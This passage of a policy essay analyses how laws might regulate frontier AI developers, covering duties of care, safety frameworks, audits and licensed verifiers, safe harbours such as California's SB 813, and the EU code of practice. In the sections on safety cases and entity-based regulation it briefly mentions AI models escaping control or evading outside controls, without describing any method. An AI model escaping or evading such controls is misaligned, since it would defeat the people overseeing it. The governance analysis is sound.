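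The Court of Appeal had explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million a year and would halve a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of a £10 billion disaster. It would prevent an expected loss of £500,000 a year, and a court would have to decide whether paying four times that is grossly disproportionate. But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of £5 million a year and is plainly worth buying, so the uncertainty about the probability matters more here than the legal test.

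If Parliament applied the British wording to AI, the developer in the example would struggle to defend itself. The deaths would be strong evidence of a material risk, and the clean test results would be only a partial defence. The developer would also have to explain why it had not, for instance, limited detailed biological advice to verified laboratories. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attackers' method, and British courts do consider evidence on that point.

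Changing the facts reveals other differences between the duties. The table shows whether the developer would be in breach.

| Duty | Passed every known test, then a disaster | Skipped an important known test, no harm | Left out a cheap and useful safeguard, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Probably not | Probably | Possibly, under the duty to mitigate |
| Federal bill, "acceptable levels" | Probably not | Not for that alone, though it may have departed from its own framework | No, if benefits still outweigh the risk |
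| Senate idea, goal of preventing catastrophe | No | Only if this showed that it was not really trying | Only if this showed that it was not really trying |
| Senate idea, reasonable steps | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| British wording | Yes, unless it proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Probably, if this exposed people to a material risk | Probably, if this exposed people to a material risk |

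The British wording is the most useful of these for an unmeasured hazard, because an inspector can ask about a specific precaution without calculating the total risk. But it is also the harshest on a developer that has done its best and cannot prove it.

### Does a principle give fair warning?

Companies object that they cannot obey a duty whose meaning they learn only in court. Montana once required daytime drivers to travel at a "reasonable and prudent" speed but set no numerical limit. In 1996 an officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving 85 miles an hour. The state could not say what speed would have been lawful, and in 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck down the law as too vague. Montana then set a limit of 75. If a court struck down an AI safety law for the same reason, the legislature would have no obvious number to adopt.

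Federal courts are usually more tolerant of a broad duty when it regulates businesses and carries no criminal penalty. In 2015 the Third Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission sue the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security, using a general ban on "unfair" practices. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times, so the company had some warning that its security was inadequate. A developer whose model had passed every test would have no comparable warning.

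Three years later, the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce a commission order against LabMD, a medical laboratory. The order required a "reasonably designed" security programme but did not specify what the company had to change, so a judge could not have told whether LabMD had obeyed. An AI regulator may therefore be able to rely on a broad principle in the statute, but its orders to particular developers should name the test to run or the safeguard to add.

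A statute could also require the regulator to tell a developer what is wrong and give it time to respond before imposing a fine. This is fair to the developer, but it means the first breach goes unpunished. That may be acceptable for a careless test report, but hardly for knowingly releasing a dangerous model. The law could reserve immediate penalties for developers that hid evidence or ignored a danger they had recognised.

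### Would courts judge with hindsight?

After a disaster, people overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. The researchers told another group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed. More than half of that group thought the city had been negligent.

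After an AI catastrophe, a jury would probably find the warning signs obvious, even if the developer had seen thousands of similar signs that led to nothing. This problem could become more common if more people sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to do so.

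Judges can limit hindsight by asking what people knew at the time. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court rejected a textile worker's claim for hearing damage from factory noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90. The court held, by three to two, that judges should assess safety by the knowledge and practice of the period.

An AI law could require developers to record, before each release, which tests they ran, what worried them and which safeguards they rejected. A court could then compare the decision to release with the evidence behind it. Developers might write these records mainly for a future judge, but a missing test or an unanswered warning would still be hard to hide.

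### Can a weak regulator apply a principle?

Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised banks partly through 11 broad principles. One required firms to maintain "adequate financial resources". Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace that funding. Customers queued to withdraw their savings the following month, and the government nationalised the bank in 2008.

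The FSA found in its own review that it had supervised Northern Rock badly. It had allowed up to three years between full assessments, kept poor records of meetings and given the bank no programme for reducing its risks. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

Detailed rules did not prevent Northern Rock's failure either. The bank met its capital requirements, and in June 2007 the FSA approved its use of its own risk models, which reduced the capital it had to hold. The principle about adequate resources gave the FSA the legal power to ask how the bank would survive if its lenders withdrew, but the FSA failed to use that power well.

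An AI regulator could not leave three years between assessments. Schuett and colleagues are right to call urgently for more expertise, but a statute can take effect long before a government has hired the people to apply it. Until they are hired, the regulator could concentrate on a few developers and on faults it can demonstrate, such as a skipped test or an attack that anyone can repeat.

### When principles turn into rules

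Companies often respond to a vague duty by asking what it means. The regulator publishes guidance, lawyers advise their clients to follow it, and the guidance becomes a rule in practice. Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, describes related problems in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Fear of punishment can make companies all choose the same cautious method, even though a principle is supposed to give them freedom. Without enforcement, they may ignore the principle. Principles also work best when companies and regulators trust each other, and a new regulator has had no time to earn that trust.

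Schuett and colleagues want principles to harden into rules as knowledge improves, which is desirable to a degree. But guidance could harden before anyone knows whether it works, and every developer could settle on the same weak test. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by publishing several acceptable approaches and the weaknesses of each.

A principle can remain useful after detailed rules exist. British banks sold millions of customers insurance to cover loan repayments, often to people who did not need it or could not claim on it. When the Financial Services Authority (FSA) told banks to assess complaints against its principles as well as its specific sales rules, the banks argued that this went beyond the rules. The High Court sided with the FSA in 2011, and the industry eventually paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation. An AI statute could similarly keep a general duty of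 care alongside its testing rules. A developer that passed the required tests but knew of a danger they did not cover would still have to act.

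## Can the law require a safety plan and an audit?

A legislature can also require developers to write and follow their own plans for keeping their models safe. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, is the standard account of this approach. Management-based regulation governs a company's planning, so the company has to look for hazards, choose its own precautions and keep records. A law can instead regulate the company's actions, for example by requiring it to fit a certain filter, or the results of those actions, for example by limiting pollution.

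Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring safety plans where regulators cannot easily measure results and companies differ too much for one precaution to suit them all. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition but meets the second less well, because a handful of companies build fairly similar models. However, their methods change so quickly that a precaution prescribed this year may suit none of them next year.

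American meat and poultry plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. A company that sells cooked chicken has to find the steps at which bacteria could survive, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and log the readings. An inspector compares the log with the limits. Because microbiologists know which temperatures kill salmonella, the inspector can also tell whether the company chose a sensible limit. Nobody can yet tell whether a limit on an AI model's biology test score is sensible.

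### Do compulsory plans reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from laws on toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce pollution. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to have a qualified planner certify their plan, but did not require them to carry it out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws, before and after the laws began. Comparing changes over time removed the effect of any fixed differences between the states.

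Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than other factories did. After about six years, Bennear could no longer detect the effect. Perhaps the factories made the cheap improvements first and then treated the plan as paperwork. Factories elsewhere may also have caught up.

The 30% figure may be too high, because factories reported a chemical only if they used more than a set amount. A factory that cut its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 could drop below a 10,000-pound threshold, and its recorded releases would fall to zero. Bennear later estimated that drops below the threshold could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

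An AI planning law might also work best in its first few years, while developers fix problems they had never looked for. New models could keep planning useful for longer than it is in a factory that makes the same paint every year. But Bennear could see the effect fade because factories reported their releases in pounds. AI safety has no comparable figure, so we couldn't see in the same way if safety plans stopped working after six years.

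### The American model, step by step

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer with more than $500 million in revenue that releases a frontier model in New York in March 2027 must already have a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must describe in detail how the developer handles ten matters, including its danger thresholds, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. As in California, the developer sets the thresholds itself.

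The developer must then "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which turns its own promises into legal duties. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. A developer that used no outside evaluators can presumably say so, since the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

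Every three months, the developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's law does not require an audit, although some sources say it does. Section 1421 requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and section 1422 covers reports to the state, but neither requires the developer to hire an auditor. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill required yearly audits when it was introduced but that the final version does not, which likely explains the confusion. Davis Wright Tremaine also finds no audit requirement in New York or California.

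Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes California's requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical to New York's. Levi and colleagues explain that the yearly audit in Illinois must cover the developer's compliance with the whole act and its internal controls. Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report problems, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. New York has no whistleblower provisions, although employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own plan.

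| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published and followed | Published and followed | The same, from 2028 | The same, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compliance audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly |
| Adequacy assessment | No | No | No | At least every six months, for the largest developers |

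### What can a compliance auditor certify?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with a weak framework could pass its yearly compliance audit, which checks only whether the developer followed the framework, and still fail the adequacy assessment.

A compliance auditor can do most of the job without an agreed test of how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that a senior safety officer will approve every internal deployment, and its records list 2,000 deployments. The auditor can draw 150 at random and check each for an approval. If all 150 have one, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 2% of the 2,000 lacked approval. This inference is sounder than most claims about a model's behaviour, because the auditor is sampling from a complete list.

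But the list has to be complete and written at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight under the U.S. House of Representatives bill would begin too late. The bill gives auditors access to all the records they reasonably need, but it contains no general duty to create those records as decisions are made. The framework and the first audit engagement are also due on the same day, a year after enactment, so the first auditor may have a framework to read but little history of anyone following it.

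A vague framework makes the audit much weaker. An auditor can check a promise to have 20 biologists test a model for 200 hours each, but a promise to test it "thoroughly" leaves the auditor to decide what thorough testing is. Developers also have a reason to prefer vague wording, since the law penalises them for breaking specific promises but not for making vague ones. Section 3(b) of the bill addresses this by giving the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and it calls for a review of them every year. Those requirements could include a ban on unverifiable promises.

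### What can a licensed verifier certify?

Once the bill's trigger had been met, the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer would have 14 days to describe what it would do about any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions were adequate.

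Nobody can apply the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, in seven days or six months, but a verifier could still make some useful statements.

| Statement | Could a verifier honestly sign it today? |
|---|---|
| The safeguards withstood 500 hours of attacks by a named team | Yes |
| The framework omits a danger that other developers test for | Yes |
| The developer ignored a failed test | Yes |
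| The threshold for biological risk is in the right place | Only as an expert's opinion |
| The model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | No |

Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence can issue a disclaimer, stating that they express no opinion on the accounts. The bill partly allows something similar by requiring each report to describe any limits on the verifier's ability to assess the framework. The signature certifies that the report is accurate and complete and that the verifier was qualified, independent and followed the regulations, but not that the model is safe. The bill does not provide for a disclaimer in the seven-day opinion, so the regulations should allow the verifier to answer that it cannot tell.

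The licensing rules also encourage verifiers to protect themselves. If a model they verified falls short, they keep their licence only if they can show that they reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model fell short because the developer didn't apply it. The safest report for a verifier therefore lists every conceivable weakness with a remedy for each, and an official reading it may miss the few recommendations that matter.

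### When methods become obsolete

An applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology. If the technology later makes those methods obsolete for verifying that risk is acceptably low, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence. Panels of outside experts can advise on this. The provision is one of the few in any AI bill that deals with tests becoming obsolete.

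An official can recognise an obsolete test when every new model gets full marks, or when a model in use shows a dangerous ability that the test did not detect. But verifiers will probably share methods, so one discredited test could require the Under Secretary to revoke every licence at once. The largest developers would then have no verifier they could legally hire, and section 5 does not say how long they would have to find a replacement. Faced with that, an official might well decide that the old methods were still good enough. It would be safer to suspend the method, give the verifier 90 days to replace it, and revoke the licence only if the verifier missed that deadline.

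Judging the methods would take skilled staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill omits the earlier draft's $100 million a year and its power to pay experts above the normal government scale. Under section 4(k), the Under Secretary could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of running the register of large developers.

### Who should choose the auditor?

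Auditors may be lenient towards companies that choose and pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire an auditor each year, let researchers test this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 plants. Some went on hiring auditors as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements and later paid bonuses for accuracy.

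Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants began to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show the effect of random assignment alone. The repeat measurements probably mattered a lot, but an AI regulator could copy them only for the parts of an audit that have a checkable answer.

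The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its verifier. The Act's independence rules stop a developer from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but only a few developers would be large enough to need a licensed verifier. A verifier with four clients would lose a quarter of its business by offending one of them, even if it owned no shares in any of them.

Representative Trahan's November 2026 revisions deal with assigning evaluators to developers. Trahan published an updated summary on 19 November and said the full bill text would follow (Targeted News Service). The details will matter, because an assigned evaluator still depends on the developer if the developer negotiates the evaluator's fee or can ask for a different evaluator the next year.

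Supporters of the July bill put more faith in competition. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised its "strong auditing provisions". Competition could produce better methods if customers wanted the most accurate verifier. But a developer that needs a favourable report to satisfy the law may prefer a lenient one, and the Gujarat results give reason to take that risk seriously.

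### Can audits come before standards?

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the Illinois act would require auditors to make judgements without national standards to base them on. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have these for checking records and internal controls, but none exist for AI safety.

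Financial audits also became a legal requirement before general standards for them existed. Congress required audited accounts from companies selling new securities in 1933, and American accountants did not adopt general auditing standards until 1948. The biggest push came from a fraud exposed in 1938 at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. About $20 million of its $87 million in reported assets did not exist. The auditors had not visited the warehouses to count the stock, because that was not customary. The profession made such visits normal practice in 1939.

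This history partly answers TechNet's objection, since the standards grew out of audits that the law already required. It also shows the risk, because investors had relied for years on clean reports that meant very little. Illinois reduces that risk by having auditors mainly check compliance. They need to judge whether a developer "substantially complied", a familiar kind of professional judgement.

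The opposite objection is harder to answer. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. An audit against a plan that the company wrote for itself would satisfy only the request for audits. Under all three state laws, a developer could publish danger thresholds so high that no model ever reached them and still pass every audit.

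Officials who set the thresholds today would be guessing too. But the government can regulate safety plans before it can measure the danger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists minimum requirements among the bill's rulemakings. The government could use them to make developers set their thresholds before testing, cover a common list of dangers, and explain any threshold looser than a competitor's. This falls well short of what the coalition wants, but it would stop the most obvious abuse.

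The administration has meanwhile begun with voluntary audits. AI companies made safety commitments to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

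The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has to say what the auditors should check. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and meet the deadline without ever receiving a report. A drafter turning the accord into law should add a date for the first completed report and let auditors start with the company's existing commitments while the standards are still in draft.

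### What happened to the companies' own promises

Frontier AI frameworks began as companies' voluntary promises to add certain safeguards or stop if tests showed that a model had a certain dangerous ability. The record so far is mixed, and it matters because state laws now require developers to follow such frameworks.

Some safety promises worked even when the tests were inconclusive, because companies treated doubt as a reason to act. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI did much the same when it released its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger.

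Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular public reports about risk.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and newer models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic expected, and it thought that if it paused alone, it would leave the field to less careful developers.

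Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The companies kept promises that took some money and engineering time, and they qualified the ones that might have lost them their place in the industry. A law can change that calculation by binding every competitor at once. But the state laws hold a developer only to the current version of its framework. New York lets a developer make a material change and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer whose model crossed a threshold on 1 March could loosen the threshold on 5 March, release the model on 10 March and publish the new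 version and its reasons on 4 April. The state might argue that the old version still applied until publication, but the act contains no such rule. A drafter could close this gap by making any weaker version take effect 60 days after publication, and only for models that the developer had not yet tested.

### Safety cases

An auditor looks for breaches of a list of promises, whereas a safety case requires the developer to support the claim that its system is safe enough. Britain has required a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

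*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI model's safety into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to support with current tests, but it stops working as models improve. Developers then have to rely on controls, where the evidence is mostly failed attempts to get past them, or on trustworthiness, where the evidence is weaker still.

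A regulator could learn a lot from seeing which argument a developer relies on, which a list of test scores would not make obvious. If last year's safety case relied on the model being unable to cause serious harm and this year's relies on a classifier, the classifier has become much more important, and testers should concentrate on it.

However, people who write a safety case usually believe in its conclusion already. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which an outside adviser had accepted. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor had left open more than 40% of the hazards it identified, and everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record. A safety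 case for an AI model could fail in the same way after several uneventful releases. The law could require a separate team to write the strongest case against release, and require the developer to answer it in the same document.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A safety plan usually covers a company's whole operation, so the law could apply to companies rather than to kinds of model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it often should, with companies selected by something like their total spending on AI research and development. Bank regulation is similar, since supervisors examine the bank as well as its individual loans.

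Regulating the company rather than individual models suits a period when measurement is poor. A model may be out of date before an auditor finishes examining it, but the company's habits last longer. An auditor can find out who has the power to delay a release, whether that person has ever used it, and what happened to the last employee who reported a problem. The law also covers internal use from the start, which matters because a model can escape or help build its successor before any customer sees it.

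The American texts combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest towards regulating the company, since it requires verifiers to assess internal use and governance. But it does not cover a company that spends billions on research without training a model above the computing threshold.

A spending threshold would also miss a small firm that copied a leading model's abilities by training on its answers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people outside the company can modify and run the model, and the company's duties don't apply to them. For these cases, a drafter still needs to attach some duties to the model, including an assessment before the weights are published.

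## Should following an approved standard shield a developer?

A developer can follow its safety plan, pass every audit and still face lawsuits after a disaster. Companies would like some protection in return for following approved practices, and a legislature can offer them a safe harbour to get those practices adopted early. But nobody knows how well most of these practices work for frontier models.

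Courts already give companies some credit for doing what others in their industry do. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care. But he wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Other tugs had received the storm forecast by radio and taken shelter, so a radio's value was clear.

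Meeting a government standard generally has the same limited effect. Under the federal car safety law, a carmaker that meets a federal standard can still be liable to people its cars injure. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a 1987 car without an airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. An AI law should therefore state how much following a standard protects a developer in court, and whether that changes when the regulator has approved several methods.

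### Four strengths of protection

Suppose the government had approved an equipment list for tugs, but it left out radios, and the owners had everything on it.

| Protection | What it does in court | Result for the tug owners |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The court weighs it with everything else | They could still lose |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes they were careful until the other side shows otherwise | They would probably still lose, since the cargo owners could point to the tugs that took shelter |
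| Affirmative defence | They win if they prove that they followed the list | They win |
| Immunity | The claim fails, usually before anyone examines what they did | They win without a trial |

Moving from a presumption of compliance to a complete affirmative defence matters because a court could no longer ask whether the approved standard was good enough. A developer that followed the standard would then not be liable for harm caused by something the standard left out.

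### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began with an affirmative defence and ended with the weakest protection in the table. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the first version let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. This version gave a defence to anyone sued over injury or property damage caused by a product that was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

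In a hypothetical case from the committee's analysis, a company puts certified driving software into its fleet, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue the company or the software's developer. According to the analysis, companies would also be better off not looking for dangers, since a company that knew of one might seem to have caused the harm on purpose. Certifiers would have a reason to lower their standards to attract clients, and the worst penalty for a careless certifier would be losing its designation.

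Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents injured people's lawyers, argued that good companies didn't need the defence. If a certifier's standards were good, a company could already tell the court it had met them. On this view, the defence would matter mainly when the standards were poor. This is a serious objection because nobody can yet tell good AI standards from poor ones.

Industry groups opposed the bill too, even though it offered them protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet preferred to build on established standards bodies.

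The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as a rebuttable presumption that developers with certified products exercised reasonable care. The presumption was weak because a victim could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

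The version that became law in September 2026 gives developers weaker protection. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its model caused harm. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how to designate verifiers.

Under this wording, a developer gets credit for having an audit, whatever the auditor found. A court will presumably want to see the findings, and bad findings would help the victim's case. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a reason not to volunteer for an audit.

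### What a complete shield does to incentives

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost its victims $1 billion. The developer can buy two precautions. One has an accepted test, costs $0.5 million and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The other has no accepted test, costs $2 million and cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The first prevents an expected loss of $1 million and the second prevents $5 million, so both are worth buying.

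Under full liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for the victims' losses. If a complete shield is tied to the measured precaution, a developer that takes that precaution no longer pays for the victims' losses.

| Precautions bought | Victims' expected loss | Developer's expected cost, full liability | Developer's expected cost, complete shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
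| Measured only | $9 million | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Unmeasured only | $5 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Both | $4 million | $6.5 million | $2.5 million |

A developer that minimises its costs buys both precautions under full liability. With the shield, it leaves out the more useful precaution and buys only the measured one, which is enough to comply fully with the approved standard. The shield saves the developer $6 million and raises the victims' expected loss from $4 million to $9 million.

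A weaker shield, such as a presumption that victims can rebut, does less to discourage the unmeasured precaution. Suppose victims still won a share, q, of the cases against a developer that had followed the standard. The precaution would then save the developer q × $5 million, so it would be worth its $2 million cost if q were above 40%. The developer would still have a financial incentive to take it if victims overcame the presumption half the time, but not if they overcame it a quarter of the time.

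Full liability also works less well than the table suggests, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. If this one could pay at most $200 million, the measured precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $0.2 million and the unmeasured one by $1 million. Each precaution costs more than it would save the developer, so it would buy neither. With the shield, it would at least buy the measured precaution, because doing so would lower its own expected cost from $2 million to $0.5 million. But the victims would lose $2 million in expected compensation in exchange for a $1 million reduction in their expected loss. Requiring the developer to carry insurance would deal more directly with its inability to pay.

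### The case for safe harbours

Supporters of safe harbours think liability is too uncertain to guide developers. Since jurors may judge with hindsight, a developer can't be sure that any amount of care will protect it. It may delay a useful model for fear of a lawsuit, or spend money on lawyers. With a safe harbour, the developer knows before release how much care will count as enough.

A reward can also encourage companies to take part before a law requires them to, which is useful while compulsory duties are still in draft. The academics and civil society experts who supported the first version of SB 813 argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to keep up, and that independent experts could update the requirements faster. A developer whose protection depends on a standard also has a reason to send its engineers to help write it.

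But the same developer has a reason to keep expensive precautions out of the standard. In the example, a shield that required both precautions would cost the developer $2.5 million instead of $0.5 million. It would therefore gain by spending anything up to almost $2 million to persuade the people writing the standard to omit the unmeasured precaution, and it could reasonably argue that nobody can measure it. The final SB 813 requires its working groups to include safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies. That requirement helps only if the experts can resist the engineers' arguments.

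An early shield can also make a weak test permanent, because once developers rely on the test for legal protection, replacing it takes away the protection it gave them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warns lawmakers against creating expectations too soon about which rules should exist and who should certify companies.

### Texas and Colorado

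Some state AI laws protect companies only from penalties that the state imposes. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans, among other things, developing AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime. The Attorney General enforces it, and private individuals can't sue under it. A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, user feedback, or certain other means.

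The company can also rely on an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's summary, lists compliance with a framework as a defence by itself, but the statute also requires the company to have discovered the violation through its review.

Protecting companies that find their own violations is promising because it rewards them for looking. But the Texas act's defence doesn't require a company to fix what it finds, so read literally, it protects a company that discovers a violation in testing and does nothing about it. A separate provision gives companies 60 days after a warning to correct a violation, and an AI safety law should combine the two provisions. The Texas act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care "as required under this chapter",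 but the chapter contains no general duty of care for the presumption to apply to.

Colorado has moved away from safe harbours. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have given a developer that met its requirements a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if the Attorney General sued. It would also have given a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or a similar one. Its replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments that companies needed for the safe harbour, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

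The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, gives no credit for using NIST's framework. Complying with the act is also no defence to a claim under any other law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The act mostly requires notices, records and human review. A company can meet these requirements and still use a discriminatory system, so it makes sense that compliance doesn't excuse discrimination.

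### Europe's standards and code

The EU's presumption of conformity requires regulators to show that a provider has not complied. For frontier models, Article 55 of the AI Act grants this presumption to a provider that follows a harmonised standard, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations" (myctrl.tools, *Article 55.2*). If a standard covered cybersecurity but not biological risk, the provider would have to prove in some other way that it had dealt with biological risk.

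This limit suits an immature science because committees can write standards for what they understand without shielding developers from responsibility for everything else. EU law also lets the Commission withdraw recognition of a standard that proves inadequate, which ends the presumption for everyone who relied on it.

Until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists, providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission published it in July 2025 and decided in August that it met the Act's requirements, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, they commit to writing a safety framework, setting out in advance how much risk they will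 accept, protecting their model weights and reporting serious incidents.

The safety chapter also calls for independent outside evaluations, except when a developer has searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The exception is sensible because there are few evaluators, but a developer could exploit it by searching half-heartedly.

Signing the code protects a developer less than following a harmonised standard would, because the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reserves the presumption of conformity for standards. Signatories still benefit, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the code, and it must consider their commitments when it sets a fine.

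OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Meta as the most notable company to refuse as of January 2026, and lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that had not signed. The modest reward for signing was evidently enough for most leading American developers, but many already had safety frameworks, so signing may have changed little about what they did.

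Neither the code nor a harmonised standard determines what a developer owes its victims. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products first sold after 9 December 2026. A developer can escape liability under the directive by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might often succeed when tests are poor, and it protects developers whether or not they followed a standard.

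### Immunity for verifiers

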